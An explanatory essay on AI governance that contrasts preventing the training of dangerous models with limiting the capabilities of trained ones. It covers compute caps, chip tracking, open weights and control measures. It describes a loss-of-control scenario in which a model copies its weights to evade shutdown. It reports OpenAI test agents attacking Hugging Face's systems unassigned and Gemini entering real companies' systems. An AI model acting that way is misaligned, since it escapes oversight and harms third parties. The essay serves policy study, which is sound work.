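# Limiting dangerous AI capabilities and preventing the training of dangerous systems: how the two strategies differ

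## How an AI model is made, and where it can be stopped or limited

The two broad strategies for keeping a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) model from doing harm are prevention and capability limits. Either could apply to a future model that could guide someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. Prevention means that nobody trains this model, because a law, an agreement or the developer's own decision stops the work first. Capability limits mean that the developer trains it but removes the dangerous knowledge or controls who can use it and what answers they get.

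The case is hypothetical, but developers already plan for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, adds that risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. A novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and some manual skill, so the model would supply only part of what an attack requires.

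### Weights and training compute

The models at issue are general-purpose ones, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Each is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections. Every connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. In training, software feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights store the knowledge the model has gained. Knowledge of virology, for example, builds up across the weights because the training text contained virology, without any programmer writing in a rule about viruses.

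The weights are stored as computer files. Anyone who has them, and enough chips to run the model, can use it and change it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators like this measure because they can quantify it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a large scale, once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would take more than 300 years to reach that figure, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. Developers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice to comply with the Act. The code's rules for these models are online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

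### Chips and data

A developer first needs hardware, and very few companies supply it. According to *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and ASML builds the machines TSMC depends on. Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, and CeSIA estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control about 65% of that business.

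These companies, and the governments that regulate them, can therefore intervene before any training starts. A government can restrict exports of advanced chips or impose a compute cap, a rule that forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. A cloud provider can refuse a customer. Such measures are somewhat effective because chips are physical goods that can't be downloaded. They do much less to limit models that already exist, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

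Data is harder to control from outside, because anyone with a copy can make another. The developer makes most of the decisions about it, and the developer's staff and contractors collect, clean and filter text, images and other material. This is also the earliest point at which a developer can limit what a model will be able to do. In the pathogen case, it could leave material on growing and modifying dangerous viruses out of the training data.

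### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which belong to the developer or a provider. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Researchers track progress by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, or by perplexity, which expresses the same thing on another scale. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect later training.

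The developer controls this stage and can halt a run at any time. An outside authority can also halt it if it knows about the run and has power over the developer or the data centre. The EU code calls for developers to make lighter checks at set points along the way, which they may define by elapsed time, training compute used so far or stage of development. These checks give the developer a chance to stop before the model is complete, but the partly trained weights stay on its disks until someone deletes them.

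Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and penalises poor ones. Kaplan describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. These are rather different lessons, since one round of reinforcement learning on biology problems could make the pathogen model better at laboratory planning, while another could teach it to decline requests about weapons.

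A model's capabilities are therefore not settled when pretraining ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A rule aimed at the making of dangerous models also has to cover post-training, and the developer doing that work may not have built the base model.

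### Testing and internal use

Before release, developers test what a model can do and how well its safeguards withstand attack. They do much of this testing themselves and bring in outsiders for some of it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards on one of its models, Fable 5, before release. Testing does not change the model's abilities, but the developer can respond to a bad result by withholding the model, retraining it, adding safeguards or restricting who gets it. Under the EU code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and must reduce any risk it finds unacceptable.

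Developers also use models inside their own companies, sometimes well before releasing them to the public and sometimes without ever releasing them. This internal use has become more important because it now includes AI research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. Developers also use AI to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

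While a model is used only inside the company, the developer controls it and few outsiders can see what happens. The developer can restrict which staff use the model, which networks it can reach and what it may do without a person's approval. It can also bar the model from helping to train the next one. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Keeping a model internal would stop a novice from opening an account, but not a thief or a disgruntled employee.

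### Release through a service or as open weights

A developer releasing a model chooses how much access to give. At one end, it offers a chat application. It may also let other companies send requests to the model from their own software, or let customers fine-tune a version that stays on its servers. In all these arrangements, people use the model only through the company's service, and the company keeps control of the weights. At the other end are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some developers also publish the training code and data, but many "open" models come without them.

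A developer that offers its model as a service can surround it with filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and with software that lets it browse the web or run programs. The developer can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once, or shut the service down. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and had disabled both models for every customer by late that evening. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that customers who were not foreign also lost access because the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

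An open-weight model has no such switch. The people who download it run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see or block what they do. They can use the filters that the developer supplies with the weights, or delete them, a step that *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls trivial. This freedom also makes open weights valuable. Researchers can study the model closely, a hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers, and groups that can't afford pretraining can adapt the model to their own language or trade.

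### Why nobody can recall copied weights

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can take down its own download page, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the files. This deters casual users and slows the spread. But each copy is complete and works without any contact with the developer, so anyone who saved the files can keep running them or pass them on, and no one has a list of who saved them. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

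Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but it warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The developer is responsible for protecting the weights, with whatever help governments give. A successful thief would have the model without the developer's filters and account checks.

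Other developers can also reach the same abilities without taking any files. They may train a comparable model independently, which CeSIA's *Governance Foundations* warns can happen within months. Or they may use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation needs only the teacher's answers, so it works on models offered through a service, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot push the frontier forward, because it requires a stronger model that already exists. A company that runs a service can look for customers who collect answers on a large scale and cut off their access. After a dangerous ability has spread by any of these routes, much of the remaining defence lies outside AI. For example, firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

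### What a model can do, tends to do and may do

A model might be able to give a novice working instructions for a pathogen but refuse every request for them. Its ability is what it can do when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. Its tendency is how it usually behaves, such as whether it answers or refuses a request about weapons. Permission is what its operators allow: who may use it, which tools and accounts it has, and which actions it may take without approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these "capability", "propensity" and "deployment environment", and the EU code uses "affordances" for permission and setting. For both strategies, a dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, whether or not the model ever uses it.

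A model gets its abilities, tendencies and permissions at different stages. Its abilities come from the data, pretraining and part of post-training. Its tendencies come largely from post-training. Whoever runs the finished system sets the permissions and can change them from one day to the next.

The distinction matters once the weights are copied. The new holder gets the model's full ability and its tendency to decline, but more training can often remove that tendency cheaply. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes this of safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The old permissions don't transfer with the weights, so the new holder sets their own.

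### Misuse and loss of control

A novice who uses a model to help make a pathogen is an example of misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and the model helps. The model doesn't have to malfunction. It only has to be capable of helping and available to someone who wants that help and can get past any safeguards. Using a model to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure is also misuse.

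Loss of control is a danger from the system itself. The EU code describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For example, the pathogen model, working as an agent that plans and acts with little supervision, might copy its weights to outside servers and keep running after its operators tried to stop it. That would be loss of control even if nobody had ever asked it about a virus. For this to happen, a model needs the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The tendency could come from flawed training or from a person who instructs the model to evade control.

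The two dangers can also begin at different points in a model's life. Misuse by the public can begin only after the model is released, stolen or leaked. Loss of control could begin during testing or internal use, when there are no customer requests for the developer's filters to block.

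## What separates the two strategies

Prevention and capability limits correspond to two layers of a scheme that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published on its blog in 2025. The scheme sorts most AI safety work into five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities and actions, constraining dangerous actions, withstanding the actions that get through, and adapting society to very capable AI. BlueDot's staff had interviewed more than 50 experts, whose preferred strategies ranged from central government control over AI training to fully decentralised training. BlueDot settled on defence in depth, which uses several safeguards so that one can hold when another fails.

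### How BlueDot defines "prevent" and "constrain"

The "prevent" layer is meant to stop people from building unacceptably dangerous systems. BlueDot Impact's examples include compute governance (control over the chips and data centres that AI needs), domestic regulation and international treaties. The "constrain" layer is meant to keep the systems that people do build under control "even if they have dangerous capabilities". Examples include alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend; control techniques, which monitor and restrict a model in case alignment has failed; and defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

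BlueDot's definition of prevention covers only dangerous systems built "by rogue, hostile or unsafe actors", so a careful developer could presumably build a system that a careless one could not. Some proposals go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries halt the advance of dangerous capabilities until it can continue safely, and enforce the halt by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. The agreement is optional reading for BlueDot Impact's *Prevent dangerous AI training* session. The difference between the two approaches matters because a rule that lets one trusted company proceed prevents only its rivals' versions of the system, and somebody still has to limit the trusted company's version.

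BlueDot Impact also expected people to "disagree fiercely" about where to set the threshold for "dangerous". It thought most people would allow the training of the leading language models of 2025, and most would object to training a vastly superhuman AI with no guardrails. The definitions of the layers don't narrow the very wide range between these two cases.

### Dangerous actions and dangerous capabilities

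BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course reduced the scheme's five layers to three and reworded one of them. The blog post's "Constrain dangerous AI actions" became "Constrain dangerous AI capabilities" in an outline of the course, which places this layer between preventing dangerous training and withstanding dangerous actions.

The two wordings require different evidence of success. To constrain the hypothetical pathogen model's actions, its developer has to keep the instructions from ever reaching a novice, and a filter that blocks the answer is enough. To constrain its capability, the developer has to make the model unable to produce the instructions, even for a skilled tester who has the weights and tries hard. The same model could easily pass a test of its actions and fail a test of its capability. The difference matters most if the model is stolen, because a thief can bypass the filter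 but can't extract knowledge the model never had, at least until further training adds it.

BlueDot's examples fit the older wording better. Under the heading about capabilities, BlueDot Impact lists six kinds of work:

- **Input data filtering** removes harmful material from the training data, so it affects what the model learns.
- **Alignment** changes how the model tends to behave.
- **Interpretability** examines the model's internal reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.
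- **AI control** has trusted models monitor untrusted ones and requires human approval for important decisions.
- **Robustness** work looks for jailbreaks before release.
- **Model weight security** keeps thieves away from the files.

Only data filtering aims to keep an ability out of the model. The other five methods mostly leave the ability in place and affect whether anyone can use it. Capability limits therefore fall into two kinds. Capability removal takes the ability or knowledge out of the model. Use restriction leaves it in and controls the model's outputs, users or surroundings. Training a model to refuse requests about weapons is a use restriction, even though it changes the weights, because the model still has the ability to answer.

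BlueDot Impact has since revised the course, replacing the unit on defence in depth with one called "Strategies for the AGI Transition", which has a session on "Pacing and alternative strategies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The three layers no longer appear as headings in the current outline, but by the time of the revision other people had borrowed them and changed the boundaries between them. *Stratified safety*, a post written for animal advocates, defines prevention as stopping dangerous systems from being "built or deployed", and its middle layer covers work done during training as well as afterwards. A company that trains a dangerous model and then decides not to release it has practised prevention on that definition, but not on BlueDot's, because the training has already happened.

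### Bostrom's capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar language in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human intelligence. He described two kinds of methods developers could use to keep such a system from harming them. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises the main kinds of capability control. Boxing restricts the AI's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals. Stunting limits its abilities or the information it receives, and tripwires are hidden tests that shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

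Boxing is a use restriction, since it leaves the AI's capabilities intact, while stunting is close to capability removal. But Bostrom's categories don't match BlueDot's. BlueDot puts alignment in the same layer as its other constraints, whereas Bostrom would count most alignment work as motivation selection. Bostrom's two classes also both assume that somebody builds the system, so neither is prevention.

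*Superintelligence 13* nevertheless suggests that capability control is much like slowing down AI research, because it delays the problem without solving it. Boxing, stunting and tripwires hold back one AI, and an unconstrained AI built by somebody less careful could overtake it. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as one that shares its makers' goals, or might at least help people reach a safer position. Either way, a developer that limits its own model, or decides not to train one, does not limit anybody else's.

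### Prevention, response and resilience

A second older scheme uses the word "prevention" much more broadly. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, set out three layers of defence against any risk that could kill everyone, from asteroids to engineered pandemics. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all. Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe grows into a severe global one, and resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

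p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe causes extinction.

Stopping a training run and filtering a model's answers would both usually count as prevention in this scheme, because both act before anyone comes to harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves give restricting access to dangerous information as an example of how to prevent attacks by malicious groups. To find BlueDot's distinction, one has to split c again:

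c = t × h

Here t is the probability that somebody trains the dangerous system, and h is the probability that the system causes a catastrophe once it exists. Prevention in the narrow sense lowers t, and capability limits lower h. The fit is imperfect, because a company that shuts down its service after a first attack, to stop the attacker from planning a second, is both limiting a model's use and responding to a catastrophe that has begun. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the boundaries between their own layers "aren't crisp" and that one activity may help at several stages.

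Two other schemes divide the measures differently. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) use "capability restrictions" for controls on who can access a model, what it can be used for, and the resources needed to develop one, so the term covers measures from both strategies. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, sorts measures in its *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* by the stage at which they apply: hardware and algorithms, training runs, deployment, and usage. It holds that the risk grows the later regulators step in. The training-run level includes a ban on training with dangerous kinds of data, such as material on hacking or bioweapons. BlueDot puts nearly the same measure, data filtering, under "constrain".

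### Three questions to ask about a measure

Because the labels vary so much, it is more useful to compare measures by what they do. The main questions are whether the dangerous system comes to exist, who has to comply for the measure to work, and whether anyone can undo the failure if it doesn't.

**Existence.** The two strategies differ in whether there is now a trained model that would be dangerous if its limits failed. There is one if a developer trains a model that can explain how to make a pathogen and puts it behind a good filter, but not if nobody trains the model. The test assumes the limits fail because a perfectly limited model would not be dangerous, and its developer could then claim that no dangerous system existed.

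Measures differ greatly in how many people must comply with them. PauseAI points out that rules on usage depend on every user, potentially millions of people, while rules on deployment depend on a much smaller group of developers. Prevention currently depends on an even smaller group, because few companies can afford the largest training runs. But all of them must comply, since the dangerous system will exist if even one company trains it.

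*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, draws a related distinction between individual and collective restraint. Both are forms of what an earlier essay in the series, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, calls "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. This is broader than prevention because it includes slowing down. A developer can exercise individual restraint alone, for example by using a lead over its rivals to spend longer on safety, or by dropping out of the race. Collective restraint needs several parties to slow down because of an agreement, a regulator or pressure on one another. Individual restraint is far easier to arrange, but a developer using its lead can slow down only until its rivals catch up, and one that drops out leaves the remaining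 companies to create the same risk.

Limiting the capabilities of a closed model requires much less agreement than preventing the training of dangerous systems, because the developer can quickly add a filter without asking anyone. Limits on open-weight models don't have this advantage.

The two strategies also differ in what can be done after they fail. If a dangerous system is trained despite efforts to prevent it, people can still limit its capabilities, provided that whoever has the model is willing to do so and working methods exist. When a use restriction fails on a company's own service, the company can often repair it, but it can't take back answers that people have already saved. Once a model's weights have spread, nobody can recall them.

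In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and those that have spread widely an "adaptation buffer". During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare defences. This point counts against treating either strategy as permanent. A limit on the leading models may only set the length of the buffer, and the limit's value would then depend on how people use the time.

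### The hard cases

The table applies the three questions to seven measures that are hard to classify. The last column shows which strategy each measure more closely resembles.

| Measure | Does the dangerous system come to exist? | Who has to comply? | Can anyone undo a failure? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data before training | A model exists, with a gap in its knowledge | The developer, and later anyone who holds the weights | Yes, by retraining, while the developer has the only copy. No, once others have it | Capability limits |
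| Abandoning a run halfway | Not if the stop comes early enough | The developer, and anyone with the partial weights | Yes, if the developer deletes the partial weights before anyone copies them | Prevention |
| Forbidding further training of a downloaded model | Yes, if a single holder breaks the rule | Everyone who has the weights | No, once the altered model spreads | Prevention in aim, but as hard to enforce as a rule for users |
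| Chip export controls | Not where the missing chips were essential | Chip makers, exporters and customs officials, in several countries | Partly. A government can stop the next shipment, but delivered chips keep working | Prevention |
| Keeping a model internal | Yes | The developer's staff, and its security has to hold | Yes, until a copy gets out or the model does harm from inside | Capability limits |
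| Deleting weights | It did exist, and now does not | Everyone who holds a copy | No, if someone has hidden a copy | Prevention, though it comes late |
| Capping the computing power used to run a model | Yes | Data centres, cloud companies and owners of large numbers of chips | Partly. An authority can tighten the cap, but the harm done remains | Capability limits |

**Abandoned runs and deleted weights.** If a developer halts a run of 10^26 operations at the halfway point, anyone who later gets the partial weights needs only the other 5 × 10^25 to finish it. The half-trained model may also be quite capable already, because models typically improve fastest early in training. Abandoning a run therefore counts as prevention only if the developer stops before the dangerous ability appears and also deletes the files. Even after deleting them, the company still has the data, code and people needed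 to repeat the run, so it could make the model again in much less time than it first took. A developer that wants the deletion to last also has to decide not to retrain.

Prevention is hardest to tell apart from a rule about use when people further train models they have downloaded. Somebody who teaches a downloaded model to design pathogens has carried out a training run and produced a dangerous system, so a ban on doing this is aimed at training. PauseAI suggests that a ceiling on the scale of training could cover fine-tuning as well. However, fine-tuning can use very little compute, and a ceiling low enough to catch it would also catch a great deal of ordinary work. An enormous number of people would also have to obey the rule. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. In July 2025, half of its ten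 most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. A regulator has a much better chance of influencing the one company that decides whether to publish a model's weights than the many people who download them.

Export controls on chips work through suppliers, so they don't need the consent of the developer they restrain. Carlsmith therefore treats them as a case of some countries enforcing a norm on others, in contrast to a treaty that all sides sign. They also leave domestic developers free to train. They are hard to classify because the same chips are used for research, for training and for running finished models. A country short of chips may train fewer large models, which is prevention, and will also have less capacity to run the models it already has, which is a use restriction.

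**Limits on running models.** A cap on the computing power used to run a model looks like a use restriction because it leaves the weights unchanged, but its best-known advocate, Aguirre (2025), opposes building AGI and superintelligence at all. To prevent a runaway superintelligence, *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on the rate of computation. Under a scheme in its appendix, an international agency would set the limits, and systems approaching them would have to meet common standards for both training and running. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that a system was safe.

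A strict cap on the computation used to run a model could limit how well it solves hard problems as well as how many customers it serves, because models gain ability from longer computation. It could also slow down a company that uses thousands of copies of a model to build the next one, in which case restricting the use of an existing model helps prevent the training of its successor. The cap would do little about a small model that can already help an attacker on a single machine.

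**Internal models.** Keeping a model inside the company is the clearest capability limit of the seven, but people may mistake it for prevention because the public never sees the system. Thieves and disgruntled staff are weak points in this limit, and in July 2026 the system itself proved to be another. BlueDot Impact's *Responding to the Hugging Face incident* recounts that OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests coordinated an attack on Hugging Face's systems without being assigned to do so. The attack went undetected for more than a week. The test environment lacked the full set of safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public products. Google's Gemini had also entered three real companies' systems during tests that May, although Google says it stopped once it recognised that the targets were real. All these companies could be affected without being customers or knowing that a test was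 taking place.

### Why timing is only an approximate guide

The simplest way to separate the strategies is by timing. Prevention usually acts before training, as a treaty against large training runs does, and capability limits usually act afterwards, as a filter on a chatbot's answers does.

Data filtering is the main exception. It happens before training, but BlueDot rightly lists it as a constraint. A developer who filters out virology still trains a powerful general model. Safety then depends on a gap in the model's knowledge, which people can try to fill by training it further or giving it the missing documents. Filtering out virology also does nothing about other dangers, such as a model that resists being shut down. Deleting weights is an exception in the opposite direction. It happens after training but, if it succeeds, leaves no model to steal, misuse or lose control of.

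A more reliable way to tell the strategies apart is to look at what people still have to control once the measure has worked. If prevention succeeds, there is no model to guard, but everyone able to train one must still be kept from doing so. This can take a long time, because more people become able to train one as chips and methods improve. If a capability limit succeeds, there is a trained model, and the limit has to hold against anyone who can access the model for as long as copies exist. If the danger is loss of control, the limit also has to hold against the model itself.

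This difference is partly one of degree, and can be roughly measured by how much extra work an attacker would need to do to produce the dangerous system. If nobody has trained a comparable model, the attacker would have to do a full pretraining run. With a filtered open-weight model, the attacker would need to obtain the missing material and train the model on it enough to teach it. With an open-weight model that merely refuses, a small amount of fine-tuning is often enough, and with a poorly protected chatbot, the right prompt may be enough. If restoring the filtered knowledge took as much work as training a new model, filtering would protect against that particular misuse about as well as never training the model.

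## Tools for stopping a dangerous training run

Prevention has to work against developers who want to continue training, including some in other countries. Whoever enforces a ban must define which training runs are illegal, find the chips that could perform them, check what those chips are doing, and respond to violations.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted an international agreement that covers all of these steps. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction from superintelligence unacceptable. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the halt, which could last for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

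### Defining the forbidden run

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would be monitored, and could carry out smaller runs without permission. Member states could later change both thresholds.

The ban line is well below the largest training runs of recent years. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train another as large as these two. The EU's line for systemic risk is ten times higher than the ban line. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because they think a line set too high would do enormous damage. As a result,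 many harmless projects would need approval. Critics add that nobody knows whether compute is the right thing to measure.

### Finding the chips

The coalition would then have to find the world's existing AI chips. Its intelligence and police agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reports from owners, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them.

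Most chips would be in monitored facilities. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside them. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 training operations a second. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 16 chips perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second and would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the ban threshold. The owner of one small cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would struggle to break the ban.

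Scher and colleagues reject the simpler option of tracking only new chips. New chips will soon greatly outnumber old ones, but the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, whatever their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy anyone, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

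Inspectors would first need to determine whether a group of chips is training a new model or running an existing one. Initially, this would require continuing physical access to the machines. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the checking, so a wider range of uses could be permitted with fewer inspections. Inspectors would still need to find the chips, because an owner whose location is unknown can decline to install the necessary update.

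For permitted training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would also check that developers use only approved training methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that all this access could expose commercial or military secrets.

### Why the draft also limits research

A compute cap weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs 10^24 FLOP today, the compute needed for an equally able model after n years is

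C(n) = 10^24 / 3^n

This reaches 10^22 after about 4.2 years. By then, the 16 chips that anyone may keep at home could train a model in two weeks that would have taken them four years at the start. Continued progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous too. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A method outside deep learning might need even less compute, perhaps much less.

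The agreement would therefore ban research that leads towards more capable general AI or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. The draft cites existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

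Restricting research is the hardest part of the plan to defend. Scher and colleagues themselves call it "normally a bad idea", and justify it only by arguing that a cap on compute alone would fail. The rule would also be difficult to write, because a technique that makes a harmless model cheaper to train may do the same for a dangerous one.

### Responding to a breach

The coalition would start by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. If it caught a project working towards superintelligence, it would use diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, members could act directly to disrupt the work.

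Other governments would have to respond quickly, because the agreement leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and a country that withdrew could use those chips for training again. Dismantling the chips and the factories would give other governments much more warning, perhaps a decade or more, but would sacrifice most of the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time in exchange for a plan that governments might agree to.

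They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might provide a couple of years. The conditions for ending the halt include that alignment researchers have a record of solving such problems over several years and that experts agree the methods work.

Critics worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They add that narrow legal powers and shared control would reduce the risk of abuse. A more basic difficulty is the lack of political support. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign an agreement, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building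 measures and adding restrictions over time.

### What a government would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) identifies three capacities that authorities might need: restricting training, post-training, and inference (running a finished model). If dangerous models already exist, controls on new training are no longer enough, and restricting post-training and inference becomes more important.

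They then list measures that could provide these capacities and grade each by technological readiness. A high grade means no technical obstacle remains, a medium grade means the measure needs significant further work, and a low grade means it lacks even a working prototype.

| Task | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into a few declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
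| Controlling manufacture | Spotting new chip factories; shutting factories down verifiably | Restricting equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Verifying control mechanisms in new chips |
| Monitoring chip use | Setting compute thresholds; controls at the level of the data centre | Setting capability thresholds; chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls built into chips; monitoring software; monitoring consumer computers |
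| Monitoring developers | Mandatory reporting; outside evaluation; whistleblower channels; espionage | Auditors inside companies; wider safety inspections | Automated auditors |
| Preventing spread | Limiting access to models; limiting open-weight release | Securing weights and algorithmic secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware or resist fine-tuning |
| Overseeing research | Tracking key researchers; instructing models not to help with AI research | Banning defined lines of research; monitoring researchers' work | None listed |

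The tools that are ready to use are mostly the cruder ones. In 2025 a government could already count chips, send inspectors and close a factory. But it had no reliable way to let a chip do ordinary work while proving to a rival that the chip wasn't training a forbidden model. A halt imposed at short notice might therefore have to shut down a lot of harmless computing.

The grades also measure only technology. Tracking the movements of key researchers scores "high", though many democracies would find it very hard to accept.

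Barnett and colleagues conclude that most plans for a halt depend on at least some immature technology, and that governments need to develop that technology before they want to use it. Some people who don't favour a halt give similar advice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper in which the research organisation RAND urges the United States to keep its options open, partly by getting better information about who has computing power and by building technology to verify possible agreements.

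### Caps, licences and threats of sabotage

Aguirre's plan has the same aim as the draft agreement but uses different means. It would cap both the training and running of models, largely enforce those caps through the hardware itself, and increase developers' legal liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. The cap on running models would still help if a dangerous model had already been trained, whereas the draft agreement's thresholds apply only to training. But Barnett and colleagues put controls built into chips in their lowest category, so Aguirre's plan depends heavily on technology that was not available in 2025.

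Under a licensing system, a government can approve some large training runs instead of banning them all. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would require licences above certain compute thresholds and make developers justify the safety of their systems. Barnett and colleagues' summary says the plan also prohibits some abilities outright, such as AI improving itself, and includes a treaty to keep superintelligence from being built for two decades. The draft agreement's middle band is also a kind of licence. Licensing lets useful projects continue, but somebody has to judge the applications. Scher and colleagues think nobody can yet do this for superintelligence, because regulators don't know how to align such a system any better than developers do.

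Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that rival states won't trust one another. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes deterrence through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that could upset the balance of power, so none expects to gain by racing ahead. For terrorists and other rogue actors, whom such threats may not deter, the strategy adds export controls and better security for weights and algorithms.

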